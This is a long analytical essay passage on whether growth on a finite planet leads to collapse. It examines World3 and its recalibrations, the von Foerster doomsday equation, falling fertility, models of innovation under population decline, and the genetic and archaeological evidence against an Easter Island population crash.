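The "comprehensive technology" run adds rapid improvements in pollution control, crop yields and resource efficiency. In the 2004 version of the model, the rising cost of this technology eventually causes declines but no collapse. Only the "stabilized world" run avoids declines. It has the same technology, and people also choose small families, have perfect birth control and deliberately limit industrial output in favour of health and education.

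Technology reduces the damage in these runs, but a plateau also requires people to deliberately stop growth. The model doesn't show whether they will (premise 3), because the researchers set the change in values to begin in a chosen year.

According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), World3's supporters point out that most of its runs end in collapse under varying assumptions. Other researchers had found that small changes to the model's settings can greatly alter a run, but the Australian scientist Graham Turner repeated their tests and found that the changes still didn't prevent a collapse.

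This is good evidence about how World3 behaves, but much weaker evidence about how the real world would. All the runs use the same equations, so varying the settings can't correct any error in them, such as leaving out a way people respond to scarcity.

### Comparing the model with the data

Turner compared the 1972 runs with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that the business-as-usual run matched best. Herrington repeated the comparison with the 2004 version and ten variables, including population, food per person, pollution and human welfare. For each variable, she compared the latest value and its recent rate of change with the data, and counted how often each run came closest. When runs tied, she counted the match for each of them.

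In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) measured the average gap between the model's two collapse runs and eight sets of data covering up to 50 years. A smaller gap means a better fit.

| Run | What happens in the 2004 version | Closest matches in Herrington's count | Average gap in Nebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 | 0.332 |
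| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 | 0.347 |
| Comprehensive technology | Decline without collapse | 7 | – |
| Stabilized world | Population and welfare level off | 3 | – |

The two runs that matched the data best in Herrington's count have opposite implications for premise 4, since one collapses and the other declines moderately. In both, growth stops within about a decade of 2020. The stabilized world run matched worst, although it was still within 20% of the data for most variables.

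The runs are hard to tell apart using the data because they barely differ before 2020. Their assumptions about technology and resources take decades to affect the results, and the stabilized world run changes its policies only in 2002. Herrington warns that a single new year of data could alter her count. For human welfare, the technology run was the only match because its rate of change missed the data by 40%, within her limit of 50%, while two other runs missed by 62% and 67%.

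The resource data are even less helpful. Nobody knows how much of every resource the Earth held in 1900, so Herrington compared the fraction that remains. Business as usual and the doubled-resources run start with different amounts, but the remaining fraction follows the same curve in both, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings to fit the data better. This reduced the average gap between the model and the data from 0.332 to 0.272. The adjusted model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run down. Versions with different starting values and different weights for the data showed a similar pattern.

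Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does damage rose from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible if taken literally. The fit also worsened for food and human welfare. The computer seems to have adjusted some settings to make up for faults elsewhere in the model.

Even a good fit to the past would not validate the collapse. Nebel and colleagues write that their calibration is valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganize society during a collapse in ways that World3 doesn't include. They also warn against relying on the timing of the peaks.

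That warning soon proved justified. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, reran the recalibrated model and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025. The slump "did not occur", and he suggests that the pandemic had distorted the data. Raising the original stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes made the model match world vehicle production, with a peak at about the present.

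Warm admits that vehicle production could match any of three resource estimates, depending on what happens from 2026 to 2028. His change to the estimate may be right, since the size of the stock is uncertain. But if researchers raise the estimate whenever a predicted slump fails to arrive, the model can't fail the test. A missed date counts against claims that anyone can see the crash coming in the data, though it doesn't refute the argument that growth must end.

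Some of the modellers' later work puts less emphasis on collapse. In 2012, Jorgen Randers, one of the original team, forecast that world consumption would stagnate around the middle of the century and then decline without a collapse. Nebel and colleagues report that the makers of Earth4All, a new model from 2022, no longer concentrate on scenarios with sharp falls. In the model's pessimistic scenario, social tensions rise and well-being gradually declines.

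### Prices, substitutes and the modellers' replies

Economists criticised World3 from the start. William Nordhaus objected to "measurements without data", meaning that the modellers had built equations for the whole world without enough evidence. Robert Solow argued that the model lacked prices, which rise as a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it, search for more and switch to substitutes. He also expected governments to respond to pollution with regulation and taxes.

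Prices shorten the delay in Hutchinson's equation. A mining company that expects copper to be scarce in ten years has a reason to hold some back now, which raises the price before the copper runs out. If markets work this well, growth in copper use slows early and smoothly.

Experience with fuels supports Solow. Goff points out that *The Limits to Growth* also contained simple estimates, separate from the World3 runs, of how long known reserves would last. By those estimates, oil and natural gas should have run out by 2024 even if reserves were five times larger. Goff also notes that American oil production fell from a peak of 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to 5 million by 2008, before new drilling methods raised it to 12.9 million by 2023.

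Critics have sometimes used such failures unfairly. Herrington notes that the downturns in all of the book's World3 graphs come after 2000, and traces the popular claim that the book predicted resources would run out by 1990 to an early review. Still, fossil fuels turned out to be more plentiful than assumed in the business-as-usual scenario. Randers concluded in 2000 that pollution, especially from greenhouse gases, was more likely than scarcity to stop growth.

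One of the modellers' two main replies is that the technology run already includes faster progress than history suggests, and output still declines. Goff answers that technology has too small a role in the run, because progress in it eventually stalls. So they disagree about whether each new problem must be more expensive to solve than the last. World3 has rising costs built in, so it can't settle the question.

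The other, stronger reply is that prices often leave out the damage. Herrington cites research finding that taxes don't fully cover the social cost of pollution, and an estimate that indirect subsidies for fossil fuels are worth 6.4% of world GDP. An oil company loses money if it wastes its own oil, but nobody owns the atmosphere, and a fishing crew that leaves fish in the sea may only be leaving them for another crew. In such cases governments have to provide the feedback, and they may act decades late.

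Solow's objection therefore weakens the case for collapse from depletion much more than the case for collapse from pollution. Waste heat is more like pollution, because a power company that heated the whole planet would bear only a tiny part of the harm, so prices alone wouldn't slow it down.

### Civilizations and their planets

Astronomers have built simpler models to ask whether civilizations in general tend to crash. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) describes a population that grows by using its planet's resources and changes the planet in the process. The harsher the planet becomes, the fewer people it can support. The model has three versions: one with a single resource, one with a choice between a harmful resource and a cleaner one, and one in which the planet's changes can also become self-reinforcing.

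These models produced several outcomes. In a soft landing, the population and the planet both settle at steady levels. In a die-off, the population overshoots and then settles at a fraction of its peak. In a full collapse, the population falls towards zero. In Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene*, Frank said that some populations reached a steady level only after losing 90% of their members, and he doubted that a complex technological society could survive such a loss.

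Frank finds a fourth outcome the most frightening. The civilization notices the danger and switches to the cleaner resource, and conditions seem to level off, but the population still collapses because the switch came too late to stop changes already under way in the planet. A long delay and lasting damage can combine in this way, so a few decades of apparent stability would not prove that a civilization was safe.

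Since soft landings are possible, growth on a finite planet doesn't automatically lead to a crash. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *How do we know there is such a thing as a long-term...*, Frank said that sustainability, die-off and collapse were roughly equally likely in the model. Those odds depend on which imaginary planets and civilizations the researchers chose to try, so they don't mean that humanity has a one-in-three chance of a soft landing. The researchers drew partly on Easter Island, the case behind James Brander and Scott Taylor's well-known model of people and a slow-growing forest.

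Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced the general planet with a climate model. Burning fuel raises the birth rate in their simulation, but the resulting carbon dioxide warms the planet and raises the death rate. They summarize the race between growth and damage in one number, γ (gamma):

γ = warming that a full population would cause in one growth time / warming that the civilization can tolerate

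A full population is one at the carrying capacity. A growth time is 1/r, where r is the growth rate, so it is 50 years at 2% a year. If γ is far below 1, the population reaches the carrying capacity and then declines slowly as the planet warms. If γ is far above 1, the population peaks at a small fraction of the carrying capacity and crashes within about one growth time.

The researchers fitted the model to the Earth since 1820, assuming a tolerance of 5°C, and got a γ of 1.94. On a similar planet with a γ of 2.7, the population peaks at 10.5 billion, about half the assumed carrying capacity of 20 billion. It then halves over the next two centuries. On a planet with very little carbon dioxide at the start, where each extra tonne has a much larger effect, γ is 181 and the population peaks at about a thousandth of the carrying capacity.

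These runs show how fast an unmanaged decline might be, but they can't test whether a decline is avoidable, because the civilization never stops burning fuel or removes carbon dioxide from the air. The temperature therefore keeps rising for as long as anyone is alive. Savitch and colleagues say that they left out the civilization's response and its timing. The 2018 models suggest that this response can decide the outcome.

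*Sustainability, collapse and oscillations of global climate, population and economy* (2017) models the Earth with five variables and a choice between biomass and fossil fuels. As its title indicates, its long-run outcomes include sustainability, collapse and lasting cycles. The paper looks for the settings that switch the model from one outcome to another, which is more useful than asking whether finite worlds collapse in general.

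### Garrett's heat engine

Tim Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, reaches a gloomier view from thermodynamics in *Will growth transition to collapse?* (2018). He compares civilization to a living thing that uses energy both to maintain itself and to grow. A larger body needs more energy just to stay alive, so as civilization expands, it has to find ever more fuel and materials to repair what it has already built, while using up its supplies faster. Once it can't find enough, it starts to decline.

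To support this, Garrett adds up the world's inflation-adjusted GDP over all of history, a total he calls civilization's net worth. He finds that between 1970 and 2015, each additional $1,000 of net worth, in 2005 dollars, went with an additional 7.1 watts of continuous energy use. He concludes that wealth is inseparable from energy use, and that economists who see decoupling are wrong to compare energy with a single year's GDP.

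His point about maintenance is sound, since roads and power stations need energy and materials long after people build them. The fixed ratio is much more doubtful as a law. If net worth is the sum of every year's GDP, then each year's GDP must be proportional to that year's increase in energy use. A society whose energy use stayed level would have a GDP of zero, even if it still grew food and treated the sick.

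Garrett's ratio also fits the historical record less well than it appears to. Gurovich found that a straight line fits energy use since 1965 about as well as an exponential curve. If energy use did grow in a straight line and the ratio stayed constant, yearly GDP would not have grown at all in six decades. At Murphy's figure of about 3% a year, it grew nearly sixfold. The ratio can look steady even while the yearly figures diverge, because totals built up over centuries change slowly.

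Even if the ratio held exactly, it wouldn't determine how growth ends. Garrett argues that a system becomes fragile when it stagnates, because it recovers more slowly from each small crisis and becomes more likely to suffer a large one. But he leaves open whether civilization will "gradually subside or crash like a wave on the beach".

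## Whether growth is already slowing without a crash

The danger of a crash depends heavily on premise 3, that growth does not slow in time. Human population is the best test so far, and its growth rate has been falling for about sixty years.

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, to calculate that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

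Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that humans were different because they communicate. Larger numbers of people can cooperate to protect themselves from nature, so a bigger population might grow faster. In the simplest version of this idea, the growth rate per person is proportional to the population N, so the population grows by aN² per year, where a is a constant.

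When N grows at a rate of a × N² per year, 1/N falls at a rate of a × N² / N², which is a. Because 1/N falls by the same amount every year, it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. Each doubling of N takes half of the time that remains before that date. Under exponential growth, 1/N halves at regular intervals and never reaches zero.

The best fit to the data was very close to this simple version:

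population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extrapolated backwards, the formula put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

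In 1975, von Hoerner plotted 1 divided by the world population for the previous 300 years. The points lay close to a straight line that reached zero in 2026, with "no indication of any beginning saturation" up to 1970. He also estimated that the Earth could feed 180 billion people if wheat covered all the land. The population would reach that number in 2025 if it followed the same curve.

Growth had already begun to slow by 1972. By Harry Jones's figures, population growth peaked at 2.2% a year in the early 1960s, and von Hoerner's own figure for 1972 was 2.0%. But this was still faster than the roughly 1.8% that the equation required for that year, so a graph of 1/N did not show the slowdown.

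| Date | Population from the equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | About 3 billion |
| 1972 | 3.4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion |
| October 2026 | 2 trillion | 8.3 billion |

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that it quickly fell behind, so the formula, which had fitted 2,000 years of history, failed within about 35 years of its publication. When the date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive, the same figure that DeGeurin (2026) had given a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

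### How far growth has slowed

World population now grows by about 0.85% a year, well under half the peak rate. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% in the UN's 2013 estimate.

Population growth is slowing mainly because women are having fewer children. The global average fell from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024. A generation replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman where few children die, and at a slightly higher number for the world as a whole. More than half of all countries are already below 2.1. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which have 28% of the world's people.

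World population may peak sooner than the UN expects. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility for the first time, which no war or pandemic had caused. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put world fertility at 2.2 or lower. Their model projects a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). That is almost thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN's projected peak.

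### Why births fell

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Before it, birth and death rates are both high and the population grows slowly. Medicine, sanitation and better food then reduce deaths while families stay large, so the population grows fast. Births usually fall some decades later, and growth slows again.

Birth rates have fallen partly because more children survive. Parents who expect most of their children to live no longer need five or six births to be fairly sure of two or three adult children. Girls who stay at school tend to marry later, and women with paid jobs lose more income if they have another child. Contraception makes it easier for couples to have only the children they want, and many now want fewer. *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (Turner, 2025) also links low fertility to prosperity and women's education.

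Some governments used force to lower births. China, for example, punished parents for having too many children. But births also fell steeply in countries such as Brazil and Italy, which didn't limit family size. Famine and lack of space had little to do with the long decline. Food per person was rising in most of the world while population growth slowed.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would reduce the average family to just over two children, and thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to create. The world has come close to that family size without one. Rocha (2026), who discussed the "doomsday" paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that its purpose was to urge people to act before limits on resources stopped growth for them. Joel Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not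 allowing for the possibility that "people might choose to have fewer children".

### What the slowdown proves

The slowdown is strong evidence against premise 3 as a general rule about population. People do not always multiply at full speed until something stops them. If the UN's projection is right, population will peak at about a seventeenth of the number of people von Hoerner thought the land could feed.

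The evidence on how people respond to limits is weaker. Most of the parents who chose small families were responding to their own circumstances rather than to crowding, so we can infer little from their choices about what people would do if a limit on heat or soil were approaching. It is also uncertain whether the Earth can support 10 billion people indefinitely. Von Hoerner cited an animal researcher's work on crowding to suggest that there were already at least eight times too many people in 1972. That figure is speculative, but a population that has leveled off can still be larger than the Earth can sustain.

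The slowdown has also taken a long time. The growth rate peaked when about 3 billion people were alive, and the UN expects growth to stop about 120 years after that peak, at more than three times as many people. One reason is that a growing population has many young people. Even if each couple has only two children, births exceed deaths until the large generations grow old. The UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum. If the Earth could have supported only 6 billion people, the same voluntary slowdown would have come too late to prevent an overshoot.

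### Rising consumption per person

Demand on resources depends on population and on consumption per person, which has kept rising. Energy use quadrupled between 1965 and 2024 while the population grew about two and a half times, so the average person now uses about two-thirds more energy, an increase of nearly 0.9% a year. If energy use per person kept growing at that rate after the population levelled off, waste heat would warm the Earth by 6 K in about 700 years.

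Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, argues that falling birth rates will help the environment much less than people think. For example, the UN's population projection for 2100 is 6% lower than the one it made a decade earlier. If consumption per person grew by 1% a year, that growth would offset the difference in about six years.

A stable population makes it much easier for total consumption to level off, but does not guarantee it. Those who expect growth to slow smoothly therefore need a separate argument about consumption. Birth rates fell because many people came to prefer smaller families, but there is no equally clear sign that people want their incomes to stop growing.

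### Whether large families will take over

Population growth might also resume. In a 2019 paper, the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page criticized the UN's assumption that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-term average. Their model instead assumes that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In the model, fertility rises again in these countries, and Collins and Page concluded that world population was unlikely to stabilize in the foreseeable future. Robin Hanson's prediction of a return to subsistence also depends on this kind of selection for higher fertility.

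The mechanism works because large families contribute more children to the next generation. Suppose women have 1.6 children on average, with a variance (a measure of spread) that is also 1.6. The average child then comes from a larger family than the average woman has:

average + variance / average = 1.6 + 1.6/1.6 = 2.6 children

If the next generation inherits a fifth of this one-child difference, average fertility rises from 1.6 to 1.8. With the same variance and inheritance in each generation, it would pass 2.1 after three generations, or about 90 years. These inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If children inherited a twentieth of the difference, the same rise would take about four times as long.

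Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 that inheritance alone is not enough for long-run growth, because the group with large families must also keep enough of its children as members. If each couple in a religious community raises four children and 60% of them adopt the community's way of life, each couple adds 2.4 members to the next generation and the community grows. If only 40% do, each couple adds 1.6 and the community shrinks.

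Recent trends also support the critics. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility was still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any. It was falling in conservative and liberal societies and among people of different religions. In France, births began to fall around 1800, and there has been no lasting return to large families since.

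Still, selection for higher fertility could be happening without being visible yet. Effective contraception has been widespread for only about two generations, and before then a strong wish for children may have made less difference to family size. A country's average fertility can also keep falling while a small group within it grows. If 1% of a population doubled every generation and the rest shrank by a fifth, the small group would become the majority after about five generations, or 150 years.

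Selection therefore makes a permanent plateau doubtful, but it has little bearing on whether the slowdown of the past sixty years is real. If growth returned, the slowdown would still have given people time to learn more about the limits.

### What one planet can show

Even a complete demographic transition on Earth would be evidence from only one species. Wiley used the levelling of human population as evidence against collapse. That is reasonable for humans, but other intelligent species might not have contraception, or might not want fewer offspring when they become richer.

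The many countries that have gone through the demographic transition provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, because they share medicines, trade and television programmes, and often copy one another's habits. They show that small families can become normal in very different cultures, but they are all examples from one species and one period of history.

A single civilization that stopped growing without a crash would disprove the claim that every growing civilization must crash, but it would only weakly support the claim that most civilizations slow down safely. Humanity is not yet such a case, because its population peak is still a projection and its energy use is still growing.

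### Decline instead of a plateau

If fertility stays below replacement, the population will shrink exponentially rather than level off. At 1.6 births per woman, each generation is about 24% smaller than the last, or about 0.9% a year. At that rate, ten billion people would become one billion in about 250 years.

The economists Geruso and Spears argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that a long population decline is the most likely future. They find nothing that would automatically bring fertility back to replacement, and no country whose lifetime birth rate has fallen below 1.9 since 1950 has returned to that level. The UN's projections partly support them. In 24 countries with shrinking populations and fewer than 1.4 births per woman, the UN puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within thirty years at 0.1%.

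At South Korea's recent fertility of about 0.8 children per woman, 100 people would have 40 children, 16 grandchildren and 6 great-grandchildren. The sociologist Philip Cohen (2026), in *Inflaming population decline with math (generations bonus edition)*, accepts this calculation but thinks such arithmetic can mislead, because generations exist in families, not in populations. A country has several generations alive at once, so its population falls much more gradually at first. After a few generations, though, constant low fertility produces the same steep decline.

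The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data* points out that standard projections do not show a dramatic fall in population. It adds that nine in ten American adults have or want children, and that many feel unable to have as many as they would like, partly because of the cost. Making it easier to raise children might therefore increase births. But the UN's main projection stops in 2100, so it cannot rule out a steep fall later.

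### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Geruso and Spears also argue that ageing societies face a larger loss than the usually discussed cost of pensions and health care. People invent things that benefit everyone, so a smaller population makes slower progress. The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out the consequences in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022).

In Jones's model, living standards rise because people discover ideas. Any number of people can use an idea without wearing it out, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, and fewer people add to it more slowly. If living standards now grow by 2% a year and nothing else changes,

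growth rate = 2% × (population / present population)

If the population shrinks by 1% a year, all future work will add up to only what today's population could do in 100 years (1/0.01). A century of progress at the present 2% a year would multiply living standards by e², or about 7.4, so they can never rise beyond that level, however long the decline lasts.

Discoveries may also become harder as knowledge accumulates. The second row of this table assumes that each doubling of living standards makes further growth eight times as hard, which is close to an earlier estimate by Jones and colleagues for the American economy. The figures come from applying the model's equations over 1,000 years:

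| Difficulty of finding ideas | Living standards if population stays constant | Living standards if population shrinks by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | About 500 million times today's | 7.4 times today's |
| Increases with progress | 3.9 times today's | 1.9 times today's |

In the right-hand column, the population would have fallen from ten billion to about 450,000. Each person would live better than people do today, but progress would have nearly stopped. In the more realistic second row, growth also slows greatly if the population stays constant, so a stable population would not sustain exponential economic growth either.

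Evidence from individual countries is more encouraging. In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Straus reports that research by the economist Andrew Scott and others found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. Turner argues that high fertility can hold back investment in schools and infrastructure. But a country with few births can use ideas from other countries, and the world's population has grown throughout the past 70 years, so this evidence can't show what would happen if the number of people discovering ideas fell worldwide.

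Jones's result also depends on people being the only source of ideas. The world could educate more people and employ a larger share of them in research, which would help until no more were available. Machines that did research would weaken the link between population and progress. According to MIT's summary of the research by Scott and colleagues, responses to ageing may be different in the age of AI than they were in the past.

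A long population decline would be a different danger from the one in the argument about growth, because no physical limit would have caused it. By Tainter's definition, even the loss of nine-tenths of humanity over 250 years would be too slow to count as a collapse. The decline would not necessarily be permanent either. At 1.6 births per woman, ten billion people would take about 2,500 years to die out, and every community would have to fail to replace itself throughout that time. A single group with large families, whose children mostly stayed in the group, would eventually make the population grow again.

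## Easter Island as the standard example of collapse

Birth rates fell before the world reached any global limit, so their decline can't show what happens when a society uses up something it needs. The usual example of that is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a Pacific island of 164 square kilometres. The nearest inhabited island is more than 1,900 kilometres away, and South America is 3,700 kilometres away. *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, by Dalton, Coats and Taylor, describes the island as a metaphor for people's relationship with their environment and for the danger of global collapse.

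Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island as a case in which resource depletion greatly reduced a population without wiping it out. Wiley uses the same case to argue that collapse doesn't spread. The islanders cut down the trees they needed for ocean-going canoes, so they could not sail away and cause the same problems elsewhere. A failing space colony might similarly lose the ability to build starships.

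Both arguments assume that the population collapsed before Europeans arrived. Later evidence makes it unlikely that the population fell as far as the traditional account describes, but doesn't rule out a smaller fall.

### Diamond's account

Jared Diamond told the island's story as a warning in *Collapse*. Polynesian settlers found an island covered in palm forest. They cleared the forest for farmland, canoes and firewood, and used timber to move the moai, stone statues of up to 80 tons. The population grew to 15,000 or more. Once the trees were gone, the islanders could no longer build canoes for fishing far out at sea, and rain washed away the exposed soil. Famine led to war and cannibalism in the 1600s, and most of the people died. Dutch crews who arrived in 1722 found a treeless island with about 3,000 inhabitants.

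This account is known as the "ecocide" theory. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota et al., 2024) compares the theory's peak population of 15,000 with the 1,500 to 3,000 people European visitors reported in the 1700s. If both figures are right, the population fell by 80 to 90%.

The peak population is the weakest part of the collapse account, because nobody counted the islanders before 1722. People inferred a large earlier population partly from the statues, which seemed too big for a few thousand poor farmers to have carved and moved.

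### A model of people and palms

Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, turned the story into a model in which people are the predator and the island's resources are the prey. The model treats forest and soil as a single stock. With their numbers for Easter Island, the changes in each decade are:

change in stock = r × S × (1 − S/12,000) − 0.000004 × N × S

change in population = N × (0.000016 × S − 0.1)

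S is the size of the stock, which starts at its maximum of 12,000 units. N is the number of people, and r is the stock's growth rate per decade when the stock is small. The stock regrows logistically, and the harvest increases with both the population and the remaining stock. The population would shrink by 10% a decade with nothing to harvest, and it grows whenever the stock is above 6,250 units.

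The population overshoots because an untouched forest holds many years' growth. The first settlers can feed themselves with about a fifth of their working time. The population keeps growing until it has used up almost half the forest, and by then there are far more people than regrowth alone can support.

The size of the overshoot depends on r, the rate at which the forest regrows. Brander and Taylor identify the island's main tree as the Chilean wine palm, which takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, so they set r at 4% a decade. In their model, 40 settlers arrive around AD 400, and the population reaches about 10,000 after some 900 years. By 1722 it has fallen to 3,800, not far from the 3,000 that Dutch visitors reported, and it would eventually settle at about 4,800.

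The coconut and fan palms of other Polynesian islands bear fruit within seven to ten years. When Brander and Taylor raise the forest's growth rate, r, to 35% a decade in their model, the population peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a drop too small for archaeologists to notice. This might explain why most large Polynesian islands show no similar crash, even though settlers transformed those islands too.

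The model's population can also die out. If the full stock is smaller than 6,250 units and nothing else changes, deaths always exceed births. Brander and Taylor suggest that this could explain the twelve "mystery islands" that Polynesians had settled but that were empty when Europeans found them. All but one had a relatively small carrying capacity. These islands may be better examples of permanent local collapse than Easter Island, although their people might have sailed away.

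Nobody in the model owns the forest or limits the harvest. Brander and Taylor defend this assumption by estimating that, even when the forest was disappearing fastest, it would have shrunk by no more than 5% in a typical lifetime, so people may not have noticed. They also estimate that someone who planted a palm would probably have died before it bore fruit. Both are good reasons to think growth might not slow in time (premise 3).

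The model gives less support to premise 4, that reaching the limit causes a crash. Its population never shrinks by more than about 0.3% a year, or roughly 8% over thirty years, which is far slower than the collapse through famine and war that Diamond describes. The model's match with the Dutch estimate also provides little independent support, because Brander and Taylor chose their numbers to fit what researchers then believed about the island.

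### When the settlers arrived

One of those beliefs was that people first settled the island in AD 400, which now looks about 800 years too early. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) dates the first settlement to the twelfth or thirteenth century.

The later date makes a large difference to the model. If 40 settlers arrive in 1200 and everything else stays the same, Brander and Taylor's equations give a population of somewhat more than 3,000 in 1722, still growing, with nearly nine-tenths of the stock left. This matches the Dutch estimate without any crash, but it doesn't explain why the forest had gone. For the forest to disappear in five centuries, either the islanders cleared it much faster than the model assumes or something else also destroyed trees. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues mention the rats that Polynesian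 settlers brought with them, which probably contributed to the loss of trees on other islands too.

Radiocarbon dates can also give a rough record of population, because more people usually leave more charcoal and other datable remains. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020), which takes the older view, uses 244 dates from 95 archaeological sites to estimate population change. But the number of dates also depends on where archaeologists dug and which samples they chose. The analysis leaves out 32 samples with very young radiocarbon ages. Such samples can come from any time between the late 1600s and the twentieth century, so leaving them out could make the population seem to fall earlier than it did.

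In the 2021 study, researchers simulated many populations that responded to environmental change in different ways, worked out what radiocarbon record each would have left, and kept the histories that resembled the real record. The study concludes that the population was resilient. This method is a better test than reading population directly from a curve of dates, but it still depends on the same kind of patchy record.

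### How many people the gardens could feed

Another test of the theory is whether the island could ever have fed 15,000 people. The islanders grew sweet potatoes and other crops in rock gardens, where stones sheltered the plants, kept the soil moist and added minerals. An earlier satellite survey found between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres of these gardens, from which other researchers estimated that the island might have supported as many as 17,000 people.

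In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) showed that the earlier survey had mistaken some roads, lava flows and natural vegetation for gardens. They used shortwave infrared images, which distinguish minerals and moisture better, and trained a computer program on gardens they had visited. After correcting the program's obvious mistakes by hand, they found only 0.76 square kilometres of rock gardens.

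They then estimated how many people the gardens could feed under different assumptions about soil and farming. The highest estimate was 3,901 and the average was about 2,000. Adding 50 percent for fish and other crops raised the average to about 3,000, the same as the Dutch estimate. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island did not collapse from overuse of resources after all*, Davis says this confirms that the island could never have supported more than a few thousand people.

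The calculation contains a tenfold error. There are 100 hectares in a square kilometre, so 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but Davis and colleagues calculated the harvest from 760 hectares. Binghamton University, where some of the researchers work, gives the area as about 180 acres, which is also close to 76 hectares. With the correct area, the gardens could have fed at most 390 people. The average falls to about 200, or 300 with the allowance for other food.

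That is only a tenth of the population the Dutch found, so either most of the food came from elsewhere or the survey missed most of the gardens. Binghamton University also reports that the first European visitors thought gardens covered 10% of the island. That would be about 16 square kilometres, more than twenty times the area in the survey, though some of those gardens may not have contained rocks. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their images can't show very small gardens, and that modern farming and building have disturbed about 25 square kilometres of the island.

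The survey therefore weakens the case for a population of 17,000 but does not establish a maximum of 3,000. In Live Science's *Easter Island's population never collapsed because it never got that big*, the archaeologist Jo Anne Van Tilburg called the survey's conclusion an "overreach" because it relied on only one kind of evidence and oversimplified the differences in soil fertility across the island.

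### What the islanders' genomes show

Genomes provide a stronger test, because after a severe crash, later generations inherit more of their DNA from the same few ancestors. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a French museum. Collectors had taken the remains of 11 of them from the island by 1877 and the other four by 1935. All 15 were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s, but late enough that their genomes would show signs of a crash in the 1600s if one had happened.

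The researchers used patterns in the DNA to estimate the effective population size, roughly the number of people who contribute genes to the next generation. It was lowest about 28 generations, or 800 years, before the 15 were born. This is close to the date of settlement, when a small group of founders would have produced such a low point. The effective population then grew steadily, with no sign of a crash in the 1600s.

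Different histories can produce similar curves, so the researchers also simulated genomes from many possible pasts. Each simulation began with a small founding population, and some included a later fall in population. The simulations that best matched the real genomes had no later fall, and those in which only 10 to 50% of the population survived did not fit. This is strong evidence against the ecocide theory, which implies that 80 to 90% of the islanders disappeared.

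These tests might have missed a smaller loss, such as a fall of a third from 4,500 to 3,000. A second genetic measure, based on how much identical DNA people had inherited from both parents, ruled out only falls that left 20% or less of the population. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that the case against a crash rests on statistical simulations, not on direct observation of remains from the 1600s, but added that this did not make the conclusion wrong.

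The simulated growth rates are also hard to reconcile with a small group of settlers. The best matches had growth below 0.3% a year, which would multiply a population by less than five between 1200 and 1722, when the Dutch arrived. At that rate, 40 settlers would have had fewer than 200 descendants. For the population to reach 3,000, about 600 people must have settled the island, or growth must have been much faster at first and slowed later. The simulations used steady exponential growth after each fall, so they cannot show whether growth slowed this way. They are more reliable as evidence against a severe crash than as estimates of the island's population in each century.

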